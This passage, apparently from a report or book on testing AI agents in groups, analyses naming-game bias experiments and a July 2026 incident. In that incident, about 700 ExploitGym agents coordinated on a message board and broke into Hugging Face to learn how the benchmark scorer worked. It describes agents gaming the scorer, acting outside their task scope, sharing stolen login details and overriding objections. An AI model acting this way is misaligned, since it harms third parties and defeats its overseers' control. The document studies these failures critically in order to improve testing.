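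The groups also favoured particular letters. In one test with only Q and M on the list, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with an even choice. They showed no clear preference on their second move, but by the third they chose M 56.3% of the time. The preference came from how they responded to failure. After failing to match with M and then with Q, agents went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing in the opposite order they went back to Q only 45% of the time. As more agents played M, it led to more matches, so agents became more likely to keep playing it.

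All four models developed this kind of bias in the two-letter games. With ten letters, results were more mixed because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents already had preferences on their first move. When the list contained the whole alphabet, single agents overwhelmingly chose A, and so did the groups. So a group's bias sometimes amplifies one its members already have, and sometimes appears even when their first choices show none.

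Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must test alignment in groups as well as in individuals. The bias was already in the weights, since a tester could measure the 85% and the 45% by giving those histories to one agent at a time. With two letters, a tester could try every full history, because five remembered rounds with four possible outcomes each make 4⁵, or 1,024. With ten letters there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, and for agents that exchange ordinary text nobody could list them all. So in practice, the tester has to run the group to find out which histories its members will meet.

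Ashery and colleagues found that a few agents could sometimes change what a whole group did. After a group had settled on one letter, they introduced agents that always played the other. The smallest share that could overturn the agreement ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and which letter the group had settled on. The 2% came from groups of 48 Llama 3 agents, where one agent was enough. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any such agents. A fault that affects one instance in 48 would barely change an average over isolated runs, but it could decide the outcome in a group like this.

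These experiments involved a harmless choice, random pairings and models that developers have since replaced. They don't show that a group would converge as easily on something its members recognised as forbidden. An incident in July 2026 offers some evidence on this question, though without experimental controls.

### What 1,200 agents did on a shared message board

In that incident, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. This was far too much to read,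 so the researchers delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and they warn that it made mistakes.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. The benchmark's creators estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks tended to look for other ways to pass, and some found they could leave messages for one another. The main message board began on 8 July with a request for help on an impossible task, and within three hours 53 agents had posted on it. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, an attempt to find out how ExploitGym's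 automated scorer worked.

Some agents took on roles that nobody at OpenAI had assigned. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. It appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their budget left and urged them to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would give the other agents useful information. Agents could ask others to "hold" or "veto" a plan, but this did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead.

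At least one agent refused to take part in the attack because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A third vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the second agent dropped it. The third agent appears to be the one that had earlier posted working Hugging Face login details to the board. Reading only its veto would give a very different impression of it than reading only the earlier post. The researchers' scan of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

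The group could also do things that no single member could. Some information about the scorer became available only after an agent had submitted its answer and its run had ended. An agent working alone could never have used that information, however capable it was, but the agents still running could. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several other results that even a very long-running agent probably could not have reached alone, though they accept that this is hard to establish without more experiments. The agents also shared a mistake. They spent days trying to satisfy a check on how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had never put such a check into the scorer.

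### The denominators

The 700 agents are a very different share of each population they belong to.

| Share | Population | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| At most 3.5% | All the agents launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 | Only a small part of this batch joined the attack |
| About 58% | The roughly 1,200 agents that took part in the board | More than half of those that ever took part in the board also joined the attack |
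| Over 90% | The 533 agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack began | Nearly all the established members joined |

The 58% combines groups with very different rates of participation. Over 90% of the 533 established members, or at least 480 agents, joined the attack. That leaves at most about 220 attackers among the other 670 or so, or one in three. Some of those others had presumably finished before the attack began and could not have joined it.

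About 95% of the attackers were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent" and the investigators abbreviate to HPIM, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares do not show that HPIM was more likely to attack, because the number of agents launched for each model is not public. If HPIM also made up 95% of the agents launched, the two models attacked at the same rate.

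We can roughly compare the agents that reached the board, since the researchers had 1,074 HPIM transcripts and 122 Sol transcripts that mentioned it. If 95% and 5% of the 700 attackers means 665 HPIM agents and 35 Sol agents, then about 62% of the HPIM agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 29% of the Sol agents. The difference may reflect the weights, when the agents arrived, their budgets or the rounding of the 5%.

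The 700 is an estimate. Sol classified the transcripts and counted preparations, such as searching the internet for Hugging Face login details, as part of the attack. A narrower definition would give a smaller number and reduce every share in the table.

These figures combine at least two models and depend on which agents found the board and what others had posted there, so none of them is "the model's" rate of attacking. All 533 agents read the same board, and if its coordinators had chosen a different project that morning, the share that attacked might have been close to zero. For a claim about what another group would do, the agents are therefore closer to one observation than to 533. Treating them as independent would give a 95% interval of about 87% to 93%, based on 480 attackers, which is too narrow for such a claim.

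Selection makes the figures even harder to generalise. Agents usually found the board because they had an impossible task and were already looking for a way to cheat. The 533 had then spent at least four hours among others doing the same, so the figure of over 90% is probably too high for an instance chosen at random and shown the board. The 3.5% is probably too low for such an instance, because it includes thousands of agents that never found the board and so could not be recruited there.

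If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, about 18,800 never took part in the board. The share of all agents willing to join the attack could be anywhere from 3.5%, if none of those 18,800 would have joined given the chance, to 97.5%, if all of them would have. The counts alone cannot narrow this range. Considering only agents with impossible tasks helps only a little. If 30% of the 20,000 had such tasks and all the attackers were among them, about 12% of those agents attacked, but it is still unknown what the rest would have done if they had found the board.

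### Weights, situation or group

People who accept all these figures can still disagree about where the fault lies. One position is that the weights dispose the model to behave this way. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and then joined it. After OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July, newly launched agents that had not seen the old messages set up others within about two days. Researchers at OpenAI said the models involved had tended to create such boards since at least May. One of them noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments so readily.

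A second position is that the situation was at fault. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, told them to break into software, let some of them run for days and switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. The same conditions could recur for any set of weights, so they may explain at least as well as a disposition does why boards kept appearing. Two different models took part, which also suggests that the cause was not specific to one of them. But an impossible task doesn't explain why an agent takes an action it recognises as out of bounds when it could report that the task is impossible.

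The third position is that the group changed what its members did. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, after one agent reported a way to obtain files from Hugging Face. The weights and the tasks were the same before and after. But that report gave the others a means of attack as well as an example, and an isolated agent might have used the same information in the same way.

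The agents' stated reasons suggest that information mattered more than orders. Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason for each. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely, and an agent's written reasoning may omit something that influenced it.

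One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then gave a reason for continuing that fits all three positions: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The positions are compatible, because a disposition may appear only in a certain situation and a certain group. Suppose an experiment with one set of weights gave these invented rates of attack:

| | Isolated agents | Agents with a message board |
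|---|---|---|
| Possible task | 0% | 5% |
| Impossible task | 2% | 60% |

The impossible task alone adds 2 percentage points and the board alone adds 5, but together they add 60. The remaining 53 points depend on both, so there is no correct way to divide them between the task and the board. If a second model attacked 1% of the time in all four conditions, the attack rate would also depend on the weights, since the same task and board would have had no effect on that model.

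To separate the causes in the Hugging Face case, testers would need to rerun the same weights on the same tasks, with and without contact between instances, against a simulated company. They would need several groups for each condition. If all four groups with a board attacked and none of the four groups of isolated agents did, chance alone would produce that split one time in 70. With one group of each kind, chance would produce the split half the time.

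A further condition would separate the effect of information from that of other agents' presence. The testers would put the useful facts from the board into isolated agents' instructions, with no sign of other agents. If these isolated agents attacked as often as those with a board, the other agents mattered mainly as a source of information.

Testers could also study single decisions. They would take the full context of an agent just before it joined the attack and sample 50 continuations, then remove a recruiter's message from the context and sample 50 more. Comparing the two sets would measure the effect of one message on one agent, much as the made-up histories could in the naming game. It would not show how a whole group would have developed without the recruiter.

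The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in July 2026 METR asked for investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier cases. For a deeper investigation, METR also suggested ablation tests, which remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

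The August investigation had much less access than this. The researchers could not run HPIM because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and withdrawn even its own researchers' access. The agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern and how the behaviour arose in training, both of which bear directly on whether the fault lies in the weights.

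Collaboration between agents was within the scope and is the best-documented part of the report. But the analysis covers only agents that took part in the board, so there is no comparison group. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the agents that never found the board tried to attack something on their own. Testers could run the experiments on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results might not apply to the model behind 95% of the attackers.

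So far, the evidence supports the claim that the combination of these weights, many impossible tasks and a shared board produced a group that attacked a real company. None of the three positions clears OpenAI, which trained the weights, set the tasks and ran the agents side by side. Whether the attackers count as 700 individuals or far fewer depends on which account in "Which of these counts as one individual" one accepts, but the runs can be counted without settling that question.

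### What a report on a group must add

A report on a group needs all the fields in the earlier entry for Harrow 3, plus several more. It should state how many instances the testers launched, how many were in contact with others and how many ran at once. For ExploitGym, the first two numbers differ by a factor of at least 16. If the group contains more than one model or configuration, the report should give the number of instances of each, so that readers can calculate rates as well as shares of the total.

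For each channel, the report should specify who could read it, who could write to it and whether the testers kept a record. Shared memory needs its own field, because a group that starts with notes from an earlier group is not a fresh sample. Roles matter, whether the developer assigned them or they formed during the test, because a fault in an instance that gives instructions to the others can affect the whole group.

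The additional fields below are for an invented test of H3-open, the version of Harrow 3 without its deletion filter.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instances | 20 separate groups of 150, one folder per instance; at most ten running at once in each group |
| Mix of models | H3-open only, snapshot of 4 May 2026 |
| Channels | A log that every instance in a group could read and add to; testers searched the files and network records for other channels and found none |
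| Shared memory | Log empty at the start of each group and kept until its last run; nothing passed between groups |
| Roles | None assigned; in one group, later instances followed a sorting rule that an early instance had written in the log |
| Event and unit | Wrong deletion, as in the earlier test, counted for each group |
| Result | No wrong deletions in 17 groups, one each in two groups, and 38 in the group with the sorting rule |
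| Comparison | Five wrong deletions when isolated instances handled the same 3,000 folders |

The groups made 40 wrong deletions in 3,000 runs, eight times as many as the isolated instances. The rate of 1.3% would be a poor summary because an office that runs one group a day would usually lose nothing and occasionally lose dozens of files. The report should therefore give the share of groups with at least one wrong deletion, which is 15% (95% interval 3% to 38%), and the share with a large failure, which is 5% (95% interval 0.1% to 25%). Both intervals are wide because the 3,000 runs include only 20 independent groups.

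The testers' search for other channels is an essential part of the entry. OpenAI planned for its ExploitGym agents to work alone, so a report based on that plan would have listed no channels, shared memory or roles. All three claims would have been wrong within two days of the launch.
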